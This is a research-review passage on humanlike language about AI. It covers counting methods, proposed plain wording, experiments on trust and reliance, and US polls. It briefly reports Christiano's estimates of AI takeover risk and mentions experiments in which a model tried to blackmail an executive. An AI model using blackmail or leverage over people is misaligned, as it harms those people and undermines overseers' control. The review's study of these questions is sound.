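Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives some of the most alarming estimates. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year. He expects it to come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. His estimate for an actual takeover, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*,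 is lower because a system could have the power to take over and not use it. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, records that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano spoke of a "high risk" of takeover within three years. These accounts of his reasoning are about automated research and the difficulty of controlling the result, and they don't compare LLMs with brains.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less inclined to expect a sudden leap, and they don't argue from the brain either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to determine how fast AI changes the world. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones.

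So among these forecasters the comparison with brains isn't making timelines shorter. Riley and Byrnes rely on it more, and both use it to argue that LLMs will fall short. The gap between verifiable tasks, such as checking a proof, and open-ended ones, such as founding a company, may be the best test of their view. METR's researchers may have trouble tracking that gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

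## Humanlike language in research papers and policy

Researchers increasingly write about language models as if they were people. This wording could influence what researchers build and whom lawmakers hold responsible when a system does harm. Nearly all the evidence concerns humanlike wording in general, because the usual way of counting it detects brain comparisons poorly.

### How to count humanlike wording

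English speakers call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, turned this habit into a measure. Their program removes the name of a system from a sentence and uses RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in blanked-out words, to estimate how well each pronoun fits the gap. The sentence's score is

ln [P(he, she, him or her) ÷ P(it or its)]

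where P is the total probability RoBERTa gives to those pronouns.

In the invented sentence "The model struggles to understand sarcasm", a blank replaces "The model", and RoBERTa might give the human pronouns a probability of 0.06 and the non-human ones 0.02. The ratio is 3, so the score is about +1.1. For another invented sentence, "We trained the model on 10,000 images", the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.05, which give a ratio of 0.2 and a score of about −1.6. A score above zero means that a human pronoun fits better. Most real sentences score far below zero. A random sample of 300 averaged −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as probable as "he" or "she".

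Two of the researchers also judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores, looking for any hint that a system could feel, act on its surroundings or think. They agreed only moderately on the random sample until they discussed their differences and judged it again. The sentences they picked out were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. The measure therefore matches human judgment on average, but this test doesn't show how often it scores a single sentence wrongly.

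Cheng and colleagues measured humanlike language in about 600,000 computer science and statistics abstracts from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, and 55,000 from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. Scores rose in both collections between 2007 and 2023, and papers about language models scored higher than others. Nearly 14,000 news headlines about the arXiv papers scored higher than the abstracts, so journalists seem to add humanlike wording to research that already contains a good deal of it. The headlines' scores did not rise significantly over time.

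*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and posts about LLMs in health. How humanlike the models sounded varied more on TikTok and Reddit than in professional outlets, and explanations of how LLMs generate text were rare in all of these sources.

### A rise of uncertain size

To make the measure easier to interpret, Ibrahim and Cheng counted the abstracts with at least one sentence that scored above zero. Among 158,847 arXiv abstracts that mention a "system", "network" or "model", the share with humanlike wording rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention LLMs, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In the ACL Anthology, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had the highest rates.

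The newer percentages do not match the chart printed with them. Its vertical axis runs only from 12% to 30%, so it cannot show 34% or 48%. The chart may use a stricter count, which would give lower figures, since its caption describes abstracts with more than one humanlike sentence. But the paper doesn't mention a second count, and the caption to the same chart in a February 2025 draft by Ibrahim and Cheng said "at least one".

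The ACL series is another reason to doubt the higher figures. Computational linguistics had the highest scores of the ten largest arXiv categories in Cheng and colleagues' study, so it would be strange for the ACL archive to be at 11% in 2022 and computer science as a whole at 34% a few weeks later. The range on the chart's axis fits 11% better. Both the text and the chart show that humanlike wording became more common, but the 34% and 48% figures are too doubtful to quote until someone reruns the count.

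The measure also makes mistakes in both directions. "Learn" is typical of high-scoring sentences, but the human judges decided not to count it when it only meant finding patterns in data. Ibrahim and Cheng's analysis found that "achieve", "train" and "prompt" are also typical of high-scoring sentences. LLM researchers use these words constantly, so part of the rise may come from the spread of technical jargon. One of Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples says that large language models "don't actually think", so the program counts a criticism of humanlike descriptions as a humanlike description.

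Some humanlike wording also goes uncounted. Cheng and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, because such metaphors are so common in English that RoBERTa has learned to predict them. Brain comparisons are especially easy to miss. "It resembles the visual cortex" is natural English, so a sentence that compares a network to the cortex would probably score low. One low-scoring example is a sentence about DeepMind making AI models that can mimic human cognition. And if an author writes "our brain-inspired network", the program may blank out the comparison along with the name. We therefore can't tell from these counts whether brain framing has become more common.

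### What human analogies do to research

Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned with the assumptions behind the words. They describe five, one for each stage in a model's development and use:

- In training, developers assume that humanlike methods suit models best. They cut text into pieces of words, which makes models sensitive to spelling mistakes. Newer methods process raw bytes instead.
- In alignment, the work of making models safe and helpful, developers assume that a model should reason about human values. They could instead write detailed specifications for each role a model plays, such as teacher or assistant.
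- In evaluation, researchers assume that tests made for people suit models. Such tests can miss weaknesses that people don't have, such as a sensitivity to how common a task was in the training text.
- In explaining behaviour, researchers treat humanlike output as a sign of humanlike intentions. Developers who think of a flattering answer as sycophancy may try to fix it with prompts about independence, as if the model lacked confidence.
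- In designing products, developers assume that people should talk to a model as they talk to each other. Chat windows invite casual requests, though a structured format often gets better results.

Ibrahim and Cheng's examples vary in strength. Tokens can be meaningless fragments, so human analogy is a weak explanation for their use. The point about evaluation is much stronger, and it matches Millière and Rathkopf's complaint that people judge models by unjustified human standards. But Ibrahim and Cheng chose their cases to support a position, and nobody has counted the projects that researchers dropped or never started because they were thinking in human terms.

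Chain-of-thought prompting is their clearest example of an analogy that both helped and narrowed research. Researchers found that models solved more multi-step problems when prompted with instructions such as "Think step by step", which inspired a large body of work on step-by-step reasoning. The February 2025 draft also credits human cognition with inspiring the attention mechanism, but the published version replaces that example with instruction-tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

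The same analogy encouraged researchers to assume that a model must reason in words. Hao and colleagues instead let a model take reasoning steps without choosing words for them, by feeding its last internal vector straight back as the next input rather than turning it into a token. In another experiment, example solutions made of random tokens could help a model as much as real chains of thought. Ibrahim and Cheng conclude that written steps help because they resemble explanations in the training text, and they don't think this shows humanlike reasoning.

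Whether such analogies hasten or delay AGI depends on what researchers would have done without them. Thinking models are behind much of the recent progress in mathematics, so if the analogy led to them, it probably brought AGI closer. But the analogy can't explain all of that progress. Thinking models write out humanlike steps, but their training largely rewards correct final answers, a much less humanlike signal that Ibrahim and Cheng present as a move away from human analogy. It is hard to say whether the steps or the training signal contributed more.

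The analogy could have delayed AGI if wordless reasoning is better and the analogy led researchers to neglect it. Any such delay is probably short, because a company that found a better method would have good reason to use it. Reasoning in words is also worth keeping because people can read it and look for mistakes.

Cheng and colleagues also describe what they call a double bind. Humanlike descriptions encourage misconceptions, but models often perform best when people address them as people, so researchers can't easily avoid humanlike language. Comparing models to brains has little to do with this. "Think step by step", for example, is what a maths teacher might tell a pupil, and it didn't come from neuroscience.

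### Who is responsible when "the AI decided"

Humanlike wording also appears in legislation. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, a commentary Brookings published in May 2026, notes that some legal texts describe tools that "make" consequential decisions. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to score applications and rejects everyone who scores below 40. A developer chose the training data and an official chose the cut-off, but the sentence "The AI rejected the application" mentions neither of them. Brookings argues that such phrases make it harder to see who is at fault because they conflate the program's output with an institution's decision to act on it.

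It also argues that a contract requiring a system to "see an apple" is hard to enforce, because it doesn't specify the lighting, the required accuracy or the acceptable error rate. It adds that companies benefit from selling a product as an independent agent. This attracts customers, and saying that the system "decided" makes responsibility look vaguer than saying that the company configured, tested and released a product with known faults.

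Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, make a similar case in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*. They object to headlines in which chatbots lie, plot or encourage suicide, because these draw attention away from the developers. They also describe X's temporary suspension of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company. When users asked Grok why it had been suspended, it gave them inconsistent explanations. Musk then wrote that the suspension was an error and that Grok didn't know the reason. People who want to know why a chatbot failed should ask the company that runs it.

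Wording has a less clear effect on who is held liable. Liability depends on the duties a law creates, and Brookings acknowledges that many American state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor. By January 2026 OpenAI and Character.ai were facing lawsuits over suicides and homicides, so the plaintiffs evidently still blamed the companies despite talk of chatbots that "encourage" people. Similarly, readers can blame a manufacturer after seeing a headline that says its car exploded. Wording probably matters most where a law doesn't specify who is responsible, and Brookings expects better wording to improve outcomes only "at the margin".

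Williams and Tobin-Miyaji also say that humanlike wording makes AGI seem possible and moves discussion from present harms, such as bias, to hypothetical ones. This is a fair complaint if AGI is as remote as they believe. If the forecasters who expect it within a few years are right, lawmakers would be wrong to ignore it, whatever words brought it to their attention. Lawmakers can also make companies pay for present harms while preparing for later ones.

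### Proposals for replacement wording

Calls for plainer names go back fifty years. Bender and Inie recall that in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a program does. If researchers call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", they have assumed what they needed to prove. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could convince anyone that it understood something.

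Inie, Zukerman and Bender developed the idea in a 2026 article in the journal First Monday (summarised by Glessmer, 2026, in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*). They sort humanlike wording into eight categories and offer substitutes for most of them. The categories are words for thinking, the products of thinking, emotion, communication, agency, human roles, names and pronouns, and biological metaphors. The table lists some of their substitutes alongside other people's.

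| Common wording | Proposed replacement | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" | "Probabilistic automation" | Inie and colleagues, in Glessmer's summary |
| "The model shows bias" | "The model reflects bias" | Inie and colleagues, in Glessmer's summary |
| "ChatGPT assisted students" | "The students used ChatGPT" | Inie and colleagues, in Glessmer's summary |
| The model "struggles with" a task | The model's "performance is poor" on it | Cheng and colleagues |
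| "The chatbot changed its mind" | "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" | Williams and Tobin-Miyaji |
| "AI verifies identity" | A named contractor uses a face-matching algorithm with set thresholds | Brookings |

Brookings' replacement is the most useful because it adds facts. "Inconsistent outputs" is also an improvement, since it describes what a user can observe. Other replacements lose information. Changing "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT" removes the implication that the students benefited, so a researcher who had measured a benefit would need another sentence to report it. "Probabilistic automation" is accurate but describes a spam filter equally well. Experiments can test whether any of these replacements changes readers' views.

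In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Travis LaCroix and two colleagues argue that many terms like "chain of thought" have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one, which they call strategic polysemy (abstract in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"*, 2026). Their argument counters the possible defence that everyone in the field knows "chain of thought" is a technical term. A company can advertise the broad meaning and, if challenged, say it only meant the narrow one. Brookings makes a milder version of the point about "agent", "memory" and "learning", which all had legitimate technical uses before marketers adopted them.

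Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, offers a practical defence of humanlike wording. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he argued that AI is easiest to work with "if you think of it like an alien person", though he accepts that the analogy is imperfect and carries risks. The analogy may well give users better results, but that doesn't make it a good basis for a statute, whose main purpose is to establish who did what.

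Changing the words may also achieve little if the products stay the same. Bender and Inie point out that chat windows, and chatbots that call themselves "I", give the impression of a conversation partner. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) propose changing the interface because they think today's humanlike designs leave users with little awareness of the technology and the people behind it. They look for other metaphors that would make both easier to notice.

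## Experiments on anthropomorphic framing and trust

Proposals for plainer wording assume that humanlike wording changes what people believe or do. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same system or use different versions of the same chatbot. In these experiments, changing only the words in a text has had little effect. Telling people outright that an LLM is a companion makes it seem more human, and so does giving a chatbot a voice or a friendly manner. But making a system seem more human doesn't reliably make people trust it more, and there is very little evidence that they follow its answers more often.

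### The same facts in humanlike and plain words

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of wording so far. It analysed answers from 815 Americans with no background in computing who passed a reading test. Most of them read seven or eight pages of explainers, news and company announcements about either LLMs or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon.

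The researchers edited each set of texts into a humanlike and a plain version with the same facts. For the plain version, they replaced verbs such as "think" and rewrote sentences so that people used the system instead of the system acting by itself. Where the humanlike version has nobody fully understanding how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the plain version has nobody fully understanding "the mechanisms behind them". One of the texts was OpenAI's announcement of its first thinking model, which spends "more time thinking" in the humanlike version and goes through "a more in-depth computational process" in the plain one. Bender and Inie object to this kind of humanlike language.

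Participants answered questions before and after reading. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. These gave 13 outcomes. For each one, the effect of the wording is

(after − before, humanlike version) − (after − before, plain version)

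On the question about society, answers from readers of the humanlike LLM texts rose from 2.20 to 2.33 on a five-point scale, and answers from readers of the plain texts rose from 1.84 to 1.97. Both rose by 0.13, so the humanlike wording had no measured effect. The groups happened to start 0.36 apart, and comparing changes instead of final answers removes most of that difference.

An ordinary significance test can't show that an effect is absent, because an insignificant result may only mean that the study was too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

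BF₀₁ = probability of the data if the wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if it has some effect

The second hypothesis has to specify how large the effect might be. The researchers assumed that it comes from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation τ of one eighth of the answer scale, or 0.5 on a five-point scale. If the measured effect is d and its standard error is s, the Bayes factor is

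BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[−d²τ² ÷ (2s²(s² + τ²))]

If the standard error is 0.08, a measured effect of zero gives a Bayes factor of 6.3, so the data are 6.3 times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. An effect of 0.16 gives 0.9, which favours neither hypothesis. An effect of 0.24 gives 0.08, or about 13 to 1 in favour of an effect. Hou and colleagues count a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, one above 10 as strong, and anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

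With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. It was inconclusive on the thirteenth, whether AI will become as good as human teachers. For the LLM texts alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six. No comparison gave even moderate evidence that humanlike wording changed people's views.

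These factors depend on τ, which sets the width of the bell curve. A narrower curve predicts smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from no effect, so a result near zero counts less against it. When the researchers halved τ, only two of the 13 LLM outcomes and three of the 13 for recommendation systems still had a factor above 3. The study is therefore good evidence against sizeable effects but much weaker evidence against small ones.

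A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about the dangers of AI and about experiments in which a model tried to blackmail an executive. Their rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, a tenth of the scale's range. The Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence for a change, was 147,324. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, from 2.17 to 1.85, with a Bayes factor of 37. So people's views can change in one sitting, and the questionnaire can detect it.

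The Doomsday packet probably increased worry about losing control of AI, although its Bayes factor, which ignores the other groups, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked more extreme questions about losing control after the reading than before it, such as whether people might become unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 in the four other groups but by only 0.14 among the Doomsday readers.

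To test whether readers pick up humanlike language and pass it on, Hou and colleagues also asked participants, before and after reading, to describe a picture of someone chatting with a bot. Use of such language didn't rise noticeably more among those who read the humanlike LLM texts than among those who read the plain ones, and the Bayes factor for no difference was 18. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that the Doomsday readers used more of it than before, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

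None of the 13 outcomes measured trust. The closest was whether people would prefer an AI system to a human doctor for managing their treatment in 10 to 20 years, and for the LLM texts the Bayes factor was 6.7 in favour of no effect. The texts were also unlikely to surprise participants, 89% of whom had already used a chatbot. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure over months might have effects that a single sitting can't.

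### Trust in invented products

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked people about trust. Nanna Inie and Emily Bender worked on the experiment two years before their essay against humanlike language. The team invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two language and study tutors or two military drones, and wrote a humanlike and a plain pitch for each product. A restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" in the humanlike pitch and "creates a model of your dining inclinations" in the plain one.

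The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom, saw all eight pairs. Each pair had one humanlike pitch and one plain one, assigned to the two products at random. Some participants chose the product they would be more likely to trust as users, some chose the one they thought would give better output, and some answered both questions. The humanlike pitches got 51% of the choices on both questions (2,544 of 4,985 for trust and 2,529 of 4,968 for output), which is not significantly different from the 50% expected if wording made no difference.

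Humanlike wording did better for some products than for others. In the first of two studies, people asked about personal trust chose pitches that described a product as thinking or understanding 56.5% of the time. In the second study, the researchers applied each kind of wording to different products. The share for the thinking pitches fell to 49.8%, while the share for pitches that described a product as acting by itself rose from 47% to 55%. Humanlike pitches won for the same recommendation apps and personal assistants in both studies. For military drones, only 43% chose the humanlike pitch in the first study. People may well accept a humanlike shopping or email assistant more readily than a humanlike weapon.

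Participants had to choose one of two products, so their choices show which pitch they preferred but not whether either pitch made them more trusting. Many explained that they trusted neither product and had picked the less dangerous one. The products didn't exist, so the experiment also couldn't measure whether people would rely on them.

Some participants also misunderstood the plain pitches. One pitch described an email app as running on "automatic pattern matching" instead of artificial intelligence, and a participant wrote that they would trust it with their data more than any AI. They trusted the app more because the plain wording hid that it was AI. Renaming AI "probabilistic automation" would raise the same problem.

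In a 2025 experiment, John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy tested how labeling AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable" affected people's ratings and acceptance of it. Hou and colleagues report that such language did not change judgments of the product overall. Comparing these labels is a mild test of anthropomorphic wording, because people mostly use "trustworthy" for each other but use "reliable" for both people and machines.

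### Has anyone tested the brain comparison?

No published experiment seems to have varied a brain comparison alone and measured trust. The closest is a study by Inie and colleagues, which includes what they call biological metaphors among its four kinds of humanlike wording. In one pitch, Judy, a program that advises juries, has a "brain" whose "digital neurons" digest transcripts of earlier trials. In the plain version, Judy has a CPU and algorithms. Another pitch describes a dementia test as having "digital synapses", and the plain versions replace "neural networks" with "weighted networks".

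When asked about personal trust, participants chose the biological pitches 601 times out of 1,243, or 48%. The margin of error is about three points, so the biological wording gave the products little or no advantage and may have put a few people off. When asked about better output, participants chose the biological pitches 49% of the time. One participant preferred a plain pitch because they thought a product that "doesn't use neural networks" was probably more accurate.

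Inie and colleagues also report that people significantly preferred the plain version of Judy but the biological version of its rival, JurisDecide. This seems to be because more people saw those two versions together, which gave both of them extra choices. The paper's counts imply that 177 people saw the plain Judy next to the biological JurisDecide, and 138 saw the reverse. In the larger group 89 people (50%) chose Judy, compared with 60 (43%) in the smaller group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

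These pitches are a poor test of the claims in Rorvig's article. Some of the metaphors, such as a truck that follows a "metabolic principle", have little to do with brains. An advertiser's metaphor may also be less persuasive than a report that scientists have found a match between a model and brain recordings. Hou and colleagues' texts can't provide a better test, because both versions of the LLM packet call the models neural networks.

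A proper test of whether brain comparisons affect trust would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give one group an article about a chatbot, a second group the same article with an added paragraph about brain recordings, and a third group that longer version with an explanation of how little a brain score proves. All three would then use a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes, and the researchers would count how many mistakes each group accepted.

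### Videos about machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested a blunter message. They made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. They based the one part that differed on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a complex system by its physical workings, by its purpose or by treating it as having intentions. One video presented LLMs as machines by explaining how they produce text, another presented them as tools by describing the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as social companions.

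In November 2024, 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, and everyone else gave 2.40. The averages were 5.00 and 4.47 for cognitive capacities such as reasoning, and 2.15 and 1.62 for emotional ones. Ratings of bodily capacities didn't differ. Removing the five capacities that the companion video mentioned didn't change the result, so viewers had generalized to capacities it didn't mention.

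Trust followed a different pattern. People who had watched the tool video rated their trust in an LLM's output highest, at 4.77, and those who had watched the companion video, the most humanlike message, rated it lowest, at 4.31. The other two groups were in between, so it is hard to say whether the tool video raised trust or the companion video lowered it. The tool group's higher trust is awkward for Bender and Inie, who want people to describe what they use a system for, because the tool video did roughly that.

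The videos about machines and tools also made people more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.15 and 5.39, compared with 4.70 for people who saw no video). Explaining how an LLM works therefore doesn't necessarily make people more wary of it.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and also measured reliance. Participants answered eight hard two-choice factual questions, such as whether one can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with an answer and an explanation from Theta, an invented LLM. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The researchers counted how often people submitted Theta's answer.

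The companion video again made people credit LLMs with more mental capacities, but it didn't make them follow Theta more. People who watched it agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who saw no video, 75.1% for the machine video and 74.4% for the tool video. The differences were not statistically significant.

Contradictions in Theta's answers had a much larger effect. People followed 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. The drop was larger among those who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%. Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant. That would be useful, because a chatbot that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. In this experiment, though, the contradictory answers were right as often as the consistent ones, so rejecting them wouldn't by itself have made people more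 accurate.

Using the system may also weaken the effect of the message. Participants were randomly assigned to answer the questions before or after they rated LLMs' mental capacities. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.41 if they had already worked with Theta's answers and 5.83 if they had not. Ratings of cognitive capacities had also fallen since 2024, from 5.58 to 5.22 across all groups. Chen and colleagues think growing familiarity may explain the decline. If so, a vivid description probably affects people most before they have used the product.

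### A chatbot's voice and manner

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) varied the wording and voice of the system itself. They had 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to an imitation LLM. Everyone got the same answers, except that some began with "Here's what I found" and others with "Here's what the system found". Some people only read the answers, while others also heard them in a computer-generated voice.

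The voice made the system seem slightly more human. The difference was about 0.7 points on a scale with a maximum of 25, assuming the researchers used the standard coding for their statistical model. People who heard the voice also rated the answers as more accurate, even though the words were identical. But they didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, see less risk in relying on it, or say they would be less likely to check its answers elsewhere.

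The word "I" did not make the system seem more human or more trustworthy. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. The medication result would be worrying if it held up, because wrong answers about medication can do the most damage. The reversal for careers makes a general effect hard to believe. All of these measures, including the one about checking answers, are ratings, so they concern trust and not reliance.

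In the same study, people who found the system more human also found it more trustworthy, and the link was statistically very strong. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, also note some earlier support for a link between anthropomorphism and trust. The study's correlation is weaker support for the critics than it looks, because it doesn't show that seeming human causes trust. A person who likes new technology may rate the system highly on everything.

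In the experiment, each extra point of humanlikeness went with an increase of 0.26 in the log odds of a higher trust rating. If that link were entirely causal, the voice's 0.7 points would add about 0.19 to the log odds, raising the odds by roughly a fifth. Cohn and colleagues found no significant increase, but even a study of this size could miss an effect that small. The result therefore doesn't refute a causal link, but it suggests that adding a voice is an inefficient way to make people trust a chatbot.

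Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the same kind of imitation LLM on 1,530 American adults from four generations. People aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less human and less trustworthy, and its answers as less accurate, than older people did. Ratings of humanlikeness and accuracy were again higher with the voice, and the use of "I" again had no general effect. The generations did not differ in how they responded to either change.

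These systems only delivered prepared answers. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, used a real chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. First, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with it for about four minutes in their own languages. Afterwards, 68% rated it as humanlike, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious. But when asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People who rate a chatbot as conscious may therefore not mean that it has experiences.

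The researchers then built humanlike and machinelike versions and tested them on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most humanlike version had a name, such as Alex, and a human emoji. It used slang, varied the speed of its replies, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The most machinelike one had a robot emoji and gave quick, factual answers. On a five-point scale, people rated the humanlike version 0.39 points more human (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). Changing only the appearance and style, or only the warmth, had about half the effect.

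The friendly design made the chatbot seem more humanlike, but not more intelligent, competent or conscious. This bears on critics' worry that people will overrate what a system can do. The increase in humanlikeness was clear only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, and was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with survey questions and with the Trust Game, in which people stood to gain or lose something. In the usual version, a player decides how much money to send to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to send back. Humanlike design raised trust in some countries and may have lowered it in others, and neither kind of measure showed a general increase. The researchers treat their country results as exploratory, and some of these differences could be due to chance. The game measures whether people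 expect a partner to be fair, not whether they believe what a chatbot tells them about medicine.

Humanlike design often increased engagement, so a company that wants people to use its chatbot for longer has a reason to make it humanlike even if people don't trust it more. Longer use might affect trust in ways that researchers can't observe in one short conversation.

Warmth may matter more than the other features. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied how warm, competent and empathetic chatbots were in more than 2,000 conversations. Warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding how someone feels) predicted both how human a chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not humanlikeness, so a company that makes its chatbot both more competent and more humanlike could easily credit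 the wrong change for a rise in trust.

### From a humanlike impression to a bad decision

The table sets the main results side by side and separates stated trust from recorded behaviour.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Effect on beliefs about AI | Effect on trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Words in articles | No effect favoured for 12 of 13 opinions | Not measured |
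| Inie and colleagues | Words in product pitches | Not measured | Stated: humanlike pitches got 51% of choices |
| Chen and colleagues | Message of a video | Mental capacities rated 2.76 after the companion video, 2.40 otherwise (out of 7) | Stated: 4.77 after the tool video, 4.31 after the companion video. Behaviour: 74% to 77% agreement with Theta in every group |
| Cohn and colleagues (2024) | Voice and "I" | Voice added about 0.7 points of humanlikeness (out of 25) | Stated: no change in overall trust, but higher accuracy ratings with a voice |
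| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Appearance, style and warmth | Humanlikeness up by 0.39 (out of 5) | Stated and behaviour: no general increase |

The first step in the critics' argument is that humanlike descriptions raise people's opinion of a system's abilities. Chen and colleagues' companion video supports this, since it raised cognitive ratings by about half a point, but the articles and product pitches don't. The critics' case is therefore stronger against companies that sell companions than against journalists who write that a model "thinks". A comparison with the brain could resemble either kind of material. A passing metaphor is like the product pitches, but a whole article arguing that chatbots are synthetic brains is closer to the companion video, which also had a message.

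Experiments suggest that a chatbot's design affects how people judge it, whereas Bender and Inie emphasise the language used to describe it. People judged identical answers more accurate when a voice delivered them, and a friendly manner made a chatbot seem more human regardless of what had been written about it. Banning the word "thinking" from press releases would leave both effects in place. These results support Cheng and Murthy's proposal to change the interface, though companies might lose some engagement.

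The step from belief to reliance has the least support. Among these studies, only Chen and colleagues' recorded whether people followed an LLM's answers, and the averages for its four groups were within about two points of each other. Each average had a margin of error of roughly five points, so there could still be an effect of a few points, which would be small for one person but could matter a great deal across more than a billion users. In the same experiment, agreement changed by 23 points when Theta contradicted itself, so the content of an answer seems to matter far more than the label on the system.

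Overreliance was common whichever video people had watched. They agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% of the time when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. The questions were deliberately obscure, so people had little to rely on besides Theta's explanation and their own guesses, which were often wrong. Doctors or lawyers would know more about their subject and might catch more errors, but they might also be in more of a hurry.

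None of these experiments tested whether managers deploy a system too early because of how someone described it. A hospital manager who buys a chatbot usually sees a demonstration, a price and perhaps some test results, and any of these could outweigh the wording. But the manager may never use the chatbot, and using one seemed to weaken the companion video's effect on Chen and colleagues' participants.

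## Surveys of public trust and the use of AI

Critics of humanlike language worry that the public will trust AI uncritically. Experiments can test whether a description of AI changes someone's mind, but measuring how much people already trust AI takes a survey. American polls from 2026 found that people are wary of AI and use it more and more. Their wariness counts somewhat against the simplest form of the critics' claim, but most of the polls asked about AI's effects on society rather than whether people believe its answers.

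### Worry about AI

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the answers as "too fast", "about right" (27%) and "too slow" (8%).

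The same month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in total. The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern, since someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might still be somewhat concerned. In another question, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

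Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys to see how much question wording matters. Roser used only probability samples, in which pollsters choose people at random, because polls that anyone can join can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

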